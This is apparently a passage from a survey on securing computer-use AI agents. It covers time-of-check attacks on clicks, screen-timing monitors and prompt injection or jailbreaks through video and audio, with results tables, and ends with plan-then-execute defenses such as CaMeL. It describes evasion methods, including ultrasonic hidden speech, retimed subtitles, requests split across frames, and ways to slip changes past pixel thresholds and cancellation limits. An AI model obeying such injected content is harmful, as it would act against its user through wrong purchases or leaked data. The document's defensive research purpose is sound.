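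The researchers tested the check on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones for each. The best version judges each click from the picture and uses the text only to block additional clicks. It caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, taking about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-center graphics processor. Blocking 11.2% of correct clicks would cause between five and six needless interruptions in a task with 50 clicks, so the check is better suited to guarding a few dangerous buttons than to every step.

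The check includes text because many buttons look the same whether the action is harmless or not. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as Send and Confirm, checking the picture caught none of the dangerous actions, while checking the text caught all of them. The examples were easy to tell apart, though. In one, the agent's reasoning mentioned sending stolen keys, and in its harmless counterpart, it mentioned sending a weekly status report.

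In a TOCTOU attack, the agent's reasoning is usually honest and harmless, so checking the text doesn't reveal the attack. Checking the agent's old screenshot doesn't help either, because it still shows the original button. Liu and colleagues accordingly claim to cover misread screens and some tampered screenshots, but not changes between the screenshot and the click. An operator could supply a fresh screenshot, which might reveal a restricted button that has just appeared under the click, but a Buy button would look the same if the price had changed.

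The collections also need examples from the environment where the agent works. When the researchers used examples from one benchmark to judge instructions from another, the check flagged every harmless instruction. Someone who runs an agent on one company's dashboard can collect suitable examples, but the ticket agent visits sites for which nobody has collected any.

### Checking the result afterward

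Jiang and colleagues also propose a check after the action. The agent takes a new screenshot, and a model compares the result with the user's goal and the intended step. If the result doesn't match, the agent treats the step as a failure and plans again from the current page.

Having a model check the screen after each action can catch changes that earlier comparisons missed, such as a click that opened the wrong article. It requires another model call for each step, and the model's judgment can vary between runs. More importantly, it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. In DynWeb's ticket case, the page after the click doesn't show the new price, so the model might not find the mistake. The confirmation email or card statement would later show the $700 price, and the user might then be able to cancel the ticket.

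### Freezing the page or attaching a condition

None of these checks closes the gap completely, because checking and acting remain separate steps. Jiang and colleagues describe two additions to browsers that could combine the two. A freeze would briefly stop changes in one region, such as the area around the Buy button, while the rest of the page kept working. In a conditional action, the agent would send the click with a requirement, such as that the button is still the same element in the same place. The browser would test the requirement and click in one indivisible step. If the requirement was not met, the browser would instead return an error, and the agent should then look again.

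One developer has built a stronger version of the freeze. *Show HN: Open-source browser for AI agents* announces Agent Browser Protocol, a modified copy of Chromium that stops a page's scripts and drawing after each action and gives the agent a screenshot of the frozen state. According to daily.dev, the page and its clock stay frozen until the agent's next step, so the page can't change while the model reasons. daily.dev also reports a score of 90.53% on Online Mind2Web, but this benchmark measures how well an agent completes web tasks, not how well it resists attacks.

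A frozen page can still be out of date. The airline's server keeps running, so the fare can rise or a login code can expire while the page shows the old state. A freeze inside the browser also can't prevent another program from opening a window over the page.

Browsers have a related protection for people. Firefox's test code, as displayed on Searchfox, refers to a security delay during which the buttons on a newly opened notification don't respond, so that a click meant for the page can't accept a request that has just appeared under the pointer. The delay alone gives an agent little protection, because the buttons on a notification that opens three seconds before the click may already be active. It would work well with pre-execution validation, which would find a notification that opened while the model was reasoning. The delay would cover one that opened in the last 0.13 seconds before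 the click, provided the delay is longer than that.

Conditional actions could cover the price as well as the button. The agent could ask the browser to click Buy only if the page still shows $500, or only if it shows at most $600. The $600 condition fits the user's limit and avoids a needless retry if the fare rises to $550. The $500 condition is safer if the user wants the cheapest flight, since another flight may cost less once the fare has risen.

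However, a browser can check such a condition only against the page, while the airline's server determines how much the card is charged. It is therefore most reliable to include the condition in the order itself. Stock exchanges already do this with limit orders, which buy a share only at or below a price set by the customer. If an airline accepted a maximum price with each order, it could refuse the $700 sale at payment, no matter how long the agent took to click. Without such an option, the user can get some of the same protection from a payment card with a $600 limit.

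## Choosing when the agent looks at a moving screen

The checks in the last section compare the screen just before a click with the screenshot the agent used to choose that click. How often they find a difference depends partly on when the agent took that screenshot. Most agents take one screenshot per step, a set time after each action. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. The model misses a notification that appears and disappears within that interval, and it sees a video as a few unconnected stills. Keeping old screenshots in the conversation doesn't help, because none of them show what happened in between.

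### Looking too early or too late

A perception policy is the rule that decides when an agent looks at the screen and which frames reach the model. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define the timing failures that such a policy should reduce. Let o be the screenshot the agent saw, s the screen when its action a runs, and v(a, x) equal 1 if the action is valid on screen x and 0 if not. The action is stale when

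v(a, o) > v(a, s),

which puts the first section's definition into symbols. A click that was wrong from the start doesn't count.

The other two failures concern the next screenshot. After each action, the screen needs some time to become ready. A premature observation captures a half-finished page before then, while a late observation wastes time by waiting after the page is ready. Stillness isn't a reliable sign that a page is ready, since a clock can tick on a finished page and a page can pause halfway through loading. On the fare page, a premature screenshot might show $540 before the site has added taxes. The model would then compare the wrong price with the user's limit, even though no attacker was involved.

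### Waiting a fixed time

The simplest policy is to wait the same number of seconds after every action. In the official agent scripts for the OSWorld benchmark, this wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. In desktop runs by Su and colleagues, half of the actions settled within 1.22 seconds, but the slowest 1% took almost 16 seconds or longer. Any fixed wait is therefore either too short for the slowest actions or longer than most actions need.

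Their analysis gives the average time that a fixed wait of T seconds wastes per step:

∫₀ᵀ G(x) dx + c · (1 − G(T)).

G(x) is the share of actions after which the screen is ready within x seconds, and c is the time lost to one premature observation. The integral is the average idle time. Suppose the screen is ready 1 second after 90% of actions and 10 seconds after the rest, and a premature observation loses 8 seconds. Waiting 2 seconds then wastes 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 seconds per action on average, and waiting 10 seconds wastes 8.1. A program that could recognize a ready screen would lose only the time it takes to do so.

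### A small model that watches the screen

NightWatch, the system that Su and colleagues built, puts a small vision model between the screen and an unmodified agent. The program captures ten frames per second and works as follows:

1. It compares each frame with the one before. If at least 0.04% of the pixels have changed noticeably, it sends the frame to the small model.
2. The small model gives probabilities for the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading and whether the element the agent wants to click is still there.
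3. While the agent is reasoning, a new dialog, error or page with a probability of at least 0.5 interrupts it, and the agent starts the step again from the current screen.
4. Just before a click, a probability of at least 0.8 that the target has gone, changed or disappeared under something else cancels the click.
5. After an action, the program takes the next screenshot once the screen has been quiet for 0.3 seconds and the small model is at least 99% sure that it has settled.

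The small model learned to recognize when a screen has settled by training on recordings. A frame was labeled as settled if nothing significant changed for one second after it.

The researchers tested the system three times on each of 100 ordinary desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 49 browser tasks with moving content from DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark that Li and Shi introduced. With a large model, the time per desktop task outside the model's reasoning fell from 197 to 133 seconds. Total time fell by only 8%, because reasoning takes up most of it. The desktop success rate barely changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%.

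On the moving pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the large model and stayed at 34.7% with a smaller one. The rise is weak evidence of an improvement because it is smaller than the difference between two versions of the same fixed two-second wait, which scored 39.5% in the benchmark's own program and 33.3% in the researchers'. The evidence for canceling clicks is stronger. With the cancellation in step 4 switched off, the area around the target had changed before 15.9% of the clicks and similar actions the agent carried out, compared with 3.6% with it on. In one color-matching game, the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce its click. The program canceled that click, which would have hit the wrong color, and the agent's next click solved the task.

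The same tests also show how Xu's screenshot comparison performs on moving screens, since he had tried it only on nearly motionless ones. On the moving pages, adding the comparison lowered success from 39.5% to 33.3% with the large model, and on live dashboards from 70.4% to 51.9%. Su and colleagues explain that a pixel comparison can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that spoils the click. The comparison did no measurable harm on the ordinary desktop tasks, so its effect on success depends on how much the screen moves.

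### Keeping frames from between the steps

Li and Shi leave the timing of the agent's turns alone and give the model more to look at in each one. Their program samples the screen about three times a second and attaches up to five extra frames to the next screenshot. To choose them, they describe a filter with two stages. The first is a pixel test, which discards a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last frame it kept. The second applies only to frames that pass. CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content, processes the new frame, and the filter computes

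d = 1 − cos(e, e₀),

where e is the list for the new frame and e₀ the list for the last frame kept. The cosine is close to 1 when the two have similar content. If d exceeds a threshold, the filter keeps the frame and uses it as the new point of comparison.

The second stage turned out to be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 56 and 58 of DynaCU-Bench's 100 tasks with each of five ways of choosing frames, including random choice, so the released program uses only the pixel test by default.

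The full system, which also transcribes speech, raised the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 38 to 82. Better perception accounts for only part of this gain. With a better-organized prompt that listed the page's elements, but no extra frames or sound, the model completed 57. Adding the frames as plain images raised that by one. The frames added about ten tasks when the model also wrote a short description of what was new at each step, which stayed in the conversation after the program removed the images. With Gemini 3 Flash, leaving out the extra frames raised the score from 45 to 57. Su and colleagues later tested the system without the list of elements, on tasks that need no sound, and found no gain over ordinary screenshots (37.4% compared with 39.5%).

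Extra frames alone also don't prevent stale actions, since they arrive with the next scheduled screenshot and can't stop a click the model is already choosing. They can even lengthen the delay. Claude took about 0.2 seconds per step to process observations with plain screenshots and about 2.5 seconds with the full system. In the benchmark's ten games, where speed matters most, Claude's score fell from five to two.

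### Repairing an unfinished decision

If the screen changes while the agent is reasoning, the agent can start again from a fresh screenshot, but the screen may change again during the second attempt. Chen and Wang measured how often this happens. They divide a response into four events: the screen changes, the new image becomes available to the agent's program, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. An agent can miss a change, decide from an old image although a newer one is available, send an action that becomes wrong before the application receives it, or act too late. These failures can occur with the same response time, but they need different remedies.

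Each task is run under three conditions to distinguish failures caused by the moving images from failures caused by the task moving on. In Paused, the task waits for the agent. In Live, it keeps going. In Replay, the agent receives the same moving images as in Live, but an answer that was right at the start remains acceptable. An agent that succeeds in Replay but fails in Live can handle the images and fails because the task has moved on. When Qwen3.8-27B had to click a moving balloon, it succeeded in every trial in Paused and Replay and in none in Live, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

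They then compared three ways to handle a click or a typed code that the model was still preparing. The program could keep the original action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update only the position or code. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changes while the model reasons | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
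| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

In the slowest case, the original click would have landed on the balloon, and running the model again caused the miss. The second run added up to 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. Canceling and looking again therefore works well for a page that changes once and poorly for one that keeps changing.

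The updates depend on code written for each task, such as code that finds the balloon in a new frame. They also can't fix a wrong decision. In a fifth task, a trading signal switched from buy to sell, so the model had to decide again. For the ticket agent, an update can follow the Buy button when a banner pushes it down, but if the fare has passed $600, the program should drop the click.

### Training a model to reason while time passes

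The model can also learn how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to play Frogger and Snake in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one after another. After a set number of tokens, the game advanced whether or not the model had chosen a move.

The method trains the model in a game that keeps running while the model reasons, and inserts each new game state into the unfinished reasoning. At first the game updates once every 1,600 tokens, and training shortens this interval every 40 steps. The interval reaches 50 tokens after 640 steps, which requires cutting it by about 20% each time.

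A model trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 to 50 tokens. With the full method, the loss was 18% on the tasks used in training and 31% on Snake, which the model had never practiced. Training in a running game accounted for most of the improvement on Snake at 50 tokens, raising the reward from 0.01 to 0.52. The other two parts of the method together raised it only to 0.60. The experiments didn't include computer interfaces, where the model would also have to read a cluttered screen and where a hasty click often does much more harm than losing a game.

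### A hundred games that do not wait

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, October 2026), a benchmark, shows most clearly how far the leading models are from acting in real time. The researchers had coding agents build 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The tested models saw only screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The researchers could run each game at normal speed, slow it down or freeze it until the model acted.

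At normal speed and the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of the games and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5.0%. Astra's pass rate rose to 17% when the games ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. It reached 75.0% when the game paused to wait for the model. The games were otherwise the same, so time pressure caused most of Astra's failures at normal speed. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest tested setting helped mainly when the game was paused, increasing the pass rate from 58% to 75%, compared with an increase from 8% to 9% at normal speed.

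These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent fails at everyday work. The researchers built the games to require real-time action, and auditing agents looked for shortcuts that would have let a player avoid it. The games are also hard for people. One of the researchers, seeing them for the first time, passed 9 of 20. Ordinary software mostly waits for input. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs with a fixed wait, the area around the target changed before only 1.2% of the actions that had a target. They also report that 17.4% of steps were stale actions, but that measure counts any significant change anywhere on the screen, whether or not it affected the action.

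The games show that a more capable model isn't necessarily faster, so a developer can't assume that a strong agent will notice and react when a page changes. Ordinary websites usually have no reason to change faster than their users can follow, but an attacker can time changes to exploit the agent's delay.

When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose to 31.0%. On the moving keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by comparing images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. This nearly removes the gap between observation and action, but a model no longer checks each click. A script that clicks whatever looks like a certain button would probably also click a copy of that button.

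### Where an attacker could reach the watcher

None of these five papers tests its method against an attacker, so the risks below are inferences from how the systems work.

An agent that looks at the screen more often gives strangers more chances to reach the model. A message that stays on the screen for one second has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a screenshot taken every four seconds. A program that samples three frames per second will almost certainly capture the message, even though a person glancing at the screen may miss it. Li and Shi note that a number the model misreads stays in its written descriptions. An instruction that the model included in a description would stay there too, in the model's own words and without the image showing where it came from.

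Whoever controls the page can also keep changes below the filter's thresholds. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, Li and Shi's 1% limit is about 20,700 pixels, so a notice of 200 by 100 pixels could appear without causing the program to keep a frame. NightWatch's limit is much lower, at about 830 pixels, but changing $500 to $700 alters only one digit, which covers at most 600 pixels in the earlier example. The small model's questions are also the same for every application, and none is about the fare. Like Xu's patch comparison, its check before a click concentrates on the area around the target and would probably miss a changed price at the top of the page. The check takes about a quarter of a second, during which the page could change again.

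Two of NightWatch's rules against false alarms could help an attacker. If the small model classifies a change as harmless, such as a moving advertisement, the program ignores that region for the rest of the step while the agent reasons. An attacker could run an animation there first and then show something important in the same place. The program also interrupts at most twice and cancels at most two clicks per step, so that a page that keeps changing can't stop the agent forever. An attacker could deliberately trigger both cancellations, and the next click would go through. For a purchase, it would be safer to stop and ask the user when the limit is reached.

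The watcher is itself a vision model, and Su and colleagues have published its weights. An attacker could therefore try to compute images that make it wrongly report that a page has settled or that a button has not changed, as other researchers did with open models that control agents. The page also influences when NightWatch takes its screenshot, because it does so shortly after the screen becomes still. A seller could show a price of $500, hold the page still for a second and change the price once the agent's model has started to reason.

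Pausing would prevent much of this, but it requires control of the whole environment. Aggarwal and Welleck could slow every clock in their games, including those on the server. On a live site, pausing freezes only the browser's copy of the page. A paused copy is still useful for testing. If an attack works on both the paused copy and the running site, the content has misled the model, and looking faster won't help. An attack that works only while the page runs depends on timing, and a tester who runs only the paused version would miss it.

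## Handling video and sound that may carry instructions

An agent that follows a moving screen may also take in video and sound, most of it made by strangers. Advertisements play automatically, and anyone in a video call can speak or share a screen. The ticket agent might find a promotional video on the fare page, or its user might ask it to watch a review of the airline's seats before buying.

### From a stream to the model's input

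A model receives only the video frames that the program around it selects. *Towards Anticipatory Agents for Streaming Video Understanding* (2025) lists one frame per second for Gemini 1.5 Pro and several streaming models, and 64 frames in total for GPT-4o. In a ten-minute video, 64 frames is about one every nine seconds.

The program usually shrinks the frames as well. Reducing a 1920 by 1080 screen to 224 by 224 pixels, a size many vision models have used, would make 20-pixel-tall letters about 4 pixels tall and unreadable. Large subtitles might still be legible.

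A vision encoder then processes each frame, and another component combines the results into a shorter sequence. This tends to dilute faint changes to individual frames, as Tang, Dai and colleagues explain in *VIDDoS* (2026). That makes the invisible pixel patterns described earlier harder to use in video, but it doesn't remove words large enough to read.

A long stream would still fill the model's memory, so systems compress or drop older material. StreamAgent writes a short caption for each clip and merges it into a running text summary. Since the summary loses detail, StreamAgent also stores the model's internal record of earlier frames and brings back the parts that best match a new question. An instruction could therefore remain after its frame has passed, either in a caption or in a stored record that is brought back because it resembles something the user later asks about.

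Sound reaches the model in one of two ways. A speech recognizer can transcribe it into text that a filter can check, though the transcript may not show who was speaking. Alternatively, the model can encode the sound directly, which lets it use tone and voice but leaves no transcript to check unless the developer makes one separately.

### Text that appears between samples

Text that is on the screen briefly can fall between two sampled frames. If a program takes r frames per second and the text stays up for d seconds, which is less than the time between frames, the chance of catching it is r × d. At one frame per second, text shown for 0.2 seconds has a 20% chance of reaching the model. If it appears ten times at independent moments, the chance that the model receives it at least once is

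1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A person watching would see ten flickers and might not manage to read a sentence in any of them.

When text flashes repeatedly, the chances of catching each flash aren't always independent. If it flashes exactly once a second, a program that samples one frame per second catches either every flash or none, because each flash falls at the same point between samples.

A reviewer who samples the same video at different moments may also see different content from the agent. If their samples are independent, text shown once for 0.2 seconds has a 16% chance of reaching the agent but not the reviewer. Over ten independent showings, the chance that both catch exactly the same ones is about 2%. The program should therefore save the frames it sends to the model, because the original video doesn't show which frames were sent.

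### Speech that plays over the user's voice

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence on sound. The attacker plays sound near a device while its user is speaking to an AI agent. The recording contains both voices, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's. The attacker can't inspect the agent or control what the user says.

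The researchers prepared 200 pairs of harmless and malicious instructions for eight kinds of situation, such as controlling a smart home or managing money. They hid the malicious speech in ten ways, such as moving it to frequencies that people can't hear, making it resemble background noise, or using a language the user doesn't understand. They also boosted the hidden speech, compressed it to fit the time the user was talking, and worded its opening like a notice that the task had changed. They gave the mixed recordings to eleven models that accept audio and could call simulated tools. Another model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

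On average, 49.37% of the attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 26.95%, and Gemini 3 Pro the highest, 69.10%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42.0% of the users' tasks without an attack, compared with 93.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low rate may partly reflect limited ability. Across all the models, the attacks also reduced completion of the user's own task from 75.95% to 25.22%, which gives an attentive user some chance of noticing that something went wrong.

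| How the attacker hid the speech | Success rate without a filter | Success rate with the researchers' filter |
|---|---|---|
| On an ultrasonic carrier | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| As short pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| In a foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| At very high frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| In a dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| At a changed speed | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| As a whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

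The filter separates the recording into a main voice and a quieter track. It blocks the recording if the quieter track is loud enough to matter, appears to come from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. On the one model where Liu and colleagues compared defenses, the filter worked better than written warnings to the model. But it also blocked harmless requests when other people were talking nearby. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5% in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. The researchers also expect the filter to be less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's voice.

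The attacks also worked outside the simulation, though less consistently. With the attacker's speaker half a meter away, the average success rate was 69% when the speaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. In a test on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, inaudible commands took effect in about 60% of trials, and few of the 20 volunteers, all from the researchers' laboratory, noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker. The ultrasonic attack required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special speaker.

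None of these agents was listening to a video's soundtrack, and how far the results apply to one depends on how it reaches the model. If the user talks to the agent through a microphone while a video plays on the computer's speakers, the microphone records both together, as in the tests. If the computer passes the soundtrack directly to the model, the ultrasonic carrier shouldn't work because it exploits distortion in a microphone, but speech in a foreign language still could.

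The filter would work poorly on a soundtrack because it treats the main voice as the user's, and every voice in a video belongs to someone other than the user. It could also raise a false alarm when two presenters in a review talk over each other. A developer can instead apply a simpler rule that no speech from a soundtrack counts as a request.

### The same words at different times

Most research on video has studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The user supplies both the video and the prompt, so no third party is deceiving the user. The studies are still relevant because they measure how a model's response to the same words changes with the way a video presents them.

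Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TempJail*, put a harmful request into the subtitles of a five-second video, after a short dialogue leading up to it. When each subtitle stayed on screen for the same length of time, the attack worked on GPT-5 for an average of 11% of requests. A search program then varied the timing without changing the words, and the rate rose to 71%. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search raised the rate from 81% with equal timing to 92%.

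Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the search could try up to 30 schedules per request. But timing seems to matter even without a search. On another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, a random schedule raised the rate from 52% to 68% on one set of requests. The model received every frame in that test, so missed subtitles can't explain the rise. In the main tests, the models received only four frames per second and could have missed a very short subtitle, so part of the gain there may come from which words reached the model.

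Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, tested whether video is riskier than pictures. They joined up to four two-second clips related to a harmful request and printed the request at the bottom. They gave four open models either the video, the same frames as separate images, or a motionless video showing only the printed request.

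| Model | Frames as images | Motionless video | Moving video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.93% | 68.11% | 77.23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.89% | 72.26% | 72.57% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.47% | 64.66% | 64.78% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.39% | 40.82% | 49.86% |

Attacks worked better as moving video than as the same frames shown as images on all four models. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, a motionless video worked almost as well, so movement explains little of the difference there. Safety training seems to work less reliably on video input, so good results on screenshots are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a video stream.

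### What a frame-by-frame filter misses

Kang and colleagues used the difference between images and video to build a defense. Before processing a video, the model checked one randomly chosen frame as an image. This cut the average attack success rate from 67.34% to 17.37%. However, the printed request stayed on the screen throughout, so every frame contained it. Text shown for 0.2 seconds of an eight-second video would appear in a random frame only 2.5% of the time, while a model sampling four frames per second would receive a frame containing it 80% of the time.

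Checking each frame of a video separately can miss an instruction that is spread across several frames. *Scene Jail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on generated scenes in which a harmful request was written on an object, such as a notebook that a character was reading. The whole request stayed visible in one version, while the other showed it a few words at a time, so that no single frame contained all of it.

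| Defense | Whole request visible | Request split across frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 90.96% |
| The target model checks each frame | 0.04% | 72.25% |
| Llama Guard checks each frame with the prompt | 91.45% | 90.75% |
| A safety warning in the prompt | 44.78% | 45.31% |

The first filter caught almost every request that fit in a single frame, but it missed most of the split requests because each fragment looked harmless. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, barely helped with either version. The warning halved the attack success rate for both versions, probably because it applied to the model that put the fragments together.

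The scene affected the success rate too. On three models, requests succeeded 39.51% of the time on a plain white background, 69.25% in randomly chosen scenes and 94.26% in scenes chosen to suit the request. LayerX's puzzle also relied on a fictional setting.

### From a user's video to a stranger's

These success rates come from jailbreaks, in which the user's prompt tells the model to act on the text in the video, so they don't estimate the risk of injection. When Chen and colleagues replaced their tailored prompts with a plain request to answer the question shown, average success on three models fell from 94.26% to 66.40%. A stranger who uploads a video can't supply even that plain request or see the model's replies, though they may be able to rehearse on another copy of the same model.

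Injection may be easier in another respect, because the filters in these studies screened for dangerous subjects, such as forged passports. An injected instruction to choose a more expensive fare isn't about anything dangerous, so even a filter that catches nearly every harmful request could let it through.

Checking frames separately is also a weakness against prompt injection, because a model that can assemble a question from five fragments can assemble an instruction in the same way, whoever made the video. The effect of timing probably applies too, since it concerns how the model reads the subtitles, but its size could be very different when the user has asked for something else.

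A non-exhaustive search of the research literature found no test of prompt injection on a computer-use agent watching live video. The closest studies each cover part of the problem. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) has agents pause, search and swipe through a feed of short videos, but it tests ordinary tasks rather than injection. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) studies injection through email and through copies of a forum, a chat service, a file store and a code repository.

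*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a related attack that used a still picture. An agent running UI-TARS-7B-DPO was supposed to open the first recommended playlist on a copy of a music site. It did so on the clean page, but opened a promotional site instead when the page contained one altered picture of the kind a user could upload. This is a single demonstration on one open model, but a video's preview image would reach an agent in the same way.

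### Video that stalls the model

A video can also do harm by slowing the agent down. Tang and colleagues computed a small patch of pixels that makes a model keep writing when it should give a short answer. They chose the pixels to make long, repetitive text more likely and to make "Yes", "No" and the signal that ends the answer less likely. They used a conspicuous patch because video processing dilutes faint noise. They could then add the same patch to other videos without further work.

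On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered in 0.16 seconds. With the patch in the corner of the picture, it took 15.57 seconds and produced about 395 tokens instead of 2. The researchers needed the model's weights and tested only three small open models. A patch computed on one set of driving videos also worked on another, but it had much less effect on general videos.

If a program insists on answering every request in order, the delays add up. Tang and colleagues write the delay of answer t as

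D_t = r_t + max(0, D_{t−1} − Δ),

where r_t is the time needed to produce the answer and Δ the time between requests. With one request per second and 15.57 seconds per answer, the tenth answer would arrive almost two and a half minutes late. Most computer-use agents wait for one answer before taking the next screenshot, so they don't build up such a queue.

The agents would still act on an older screen. Adding the 15.41-second stall to Xu's mean gap of 6.51 seconds gives about 22 seconds. If the page changes at random, once every 10 seconds on average, the chance of a change before the click rises from 48% to 89%. An attacker could use the stall to make a TOCTOU attack easier to time.

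A strict limit on the length of each answer prevents most of the delay. These tests used a limit of 512 tokens. At the speed measured for Qwen3-VL-4B, a limit of 50 tokens would have ended the answer after about two seconds. The program should discard any cut-off answer, because an instruction to click may be incomplete, and then take a new screenshot. If answers repeatedly reach the limit on the same page, the agent should leave that page.

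### Rules for handling a stream

Withholding a video or audio stream from the agent is the safest way to handle it. The ticket agent can buy a ticket without sound, so its developer can leave out the soundtrack and turn off the microphone once the user has finished speaking. The program can also stop videos from playing automatically and cover them in screenshots. If the user asks about a video review of the seats, the program can send that video and nothing else from the page.

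When the agent does need a stream, the program should record where each part came from. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists missing source tags and trust levels among the weaknesses of these agents. For a soundtrack, the tag could give the site, the video and the timestamp. The program should keep the tag when it shortens the transcript or turns old frames into captions. The model may ignore a tag, but an ordinary program can enforce a rule based on it, such as accepting spoken requests only from the microphone. The user should then wear headphones or pause the video before speaking, so the microphone doesn't pick up the soundtrack.

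Any filter should examine the same frames the model will receive, and examine them together. A program can collect the words from successive frames, remove repetitions, add the transcript of the sound and check the result as one text, so that a split instruction appears whole. None of the studies above tested such a filter. An attacker could spread an instruction over more time than the filter covers, so the program should also check captions before it stores them.

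The last rule, which covers whatever the filter misses, is that the agent may use content from a stream to answer the user's question but not to start an action. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of injection on Android phones, recommends treating text from the agent's surroundings as untrusted data unless the user has explicitly authorized it. Under this rule, the agent can report that a reviewer found the seats narrow but can't open the booking link the reviewer mentions. The program has to enforce this outside the model, for instance by giving the model that watches the video no way to click.

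A tutorial is the difficult case, because the user wants the agent to do what the video shows. The user's request authorizes those steps, but only within the application the tutorial is about. If a photo-editing tutorial includes a step that opens the inbox, the program should refuse or ask the user. This limit is easier to enforce if the agent decides before the video starts which applications it will use.

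## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

The last rule for video was that content may help answer a question but may not start an action. A developer can apply the same rule to everything an agent reads by having the agent choose its steps before it reads anything a stranger could have written. An injected instruction then can't add a step, because the model that chooses the steps never receives it.

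### A planner that cannot see and a reader that cannot act

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the basic design in 2023, which divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and a list of tools, and writes the steps. The reader processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. When a step needs information, the interpreter calls the reader and stores the answer under a name the planner chose in advance, without ever showing the answer to the planner.

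Suppose the user asks the agent to send a flight's arrival time to a colleague. The plan is to open the booking email, have the reader extract the time, and then send that time to the colleague. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the reader receives that instruction. The reader can return a wrong time, but it can't forward anything.

A wrong value can still do harm. If the plan takes the colleague's address from an email, injected text could make the reader return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a defense against this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a short program called a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call. A policy could, for example,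 refuse to send a private document to an address that came from an email. Someone who knows both the tools and the user's wishes has to write these policies.

Because the plan exists in advance, it can also be checked and repaired before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a model of every path it could take, then use a standard verification program to search for a path that breaks a rule. If the program finds one, the planner can repair the plan. For the ticket agent, a rule could require a price check before any purchase.

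This protection fails if untrusted text reaches a planner by another route. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent summarized a database that contained an injected instruction and passed the summary to a second agent as part of a request. The second agent's planner treated the text as coming from its user and added a step to email the attacker. Sending requests and data through separate channels prevents this. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

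### Why clicks resist this design

CaMeL's original tests used tools with clear names, such as one that sends an email. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, point out that a click's effect depends on the page. Clicking the same spot might show a product on one page and pay for an order on another, so it's impossible to tell from the click alone whether it would violate a policy against unapproved payments.

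The planner also lacks information it seems to need. An ordinary computer-use agent receives an image of the screen before choosing each click, but the planner must plan without one. It has no information about whether the browser is open, where the Buy button is or whether a cookie notice covers the page. Each step multiplies the number of possible situations.

### One branching plan written in advance

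Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) offered an answer in January, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They argue that although the number of possible screens is practically unlimited, a planner can predict the few situations that matter at each step and write a branch for each. The planner produces the whole program before the agent takes its first screenshot. While the program runs, it can ask the reader to describe the screen, check a prediction or return the position of a button. For the ticket purchase, a short plan could look like this:

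1. Open the airline's site at the address the user gave.
2. Ask whether a cookie notice is visible. If it is, ask for the position of its accept button and click there. Otherwise, continue.
3. Find the search form, enter the route and date, and click Search.
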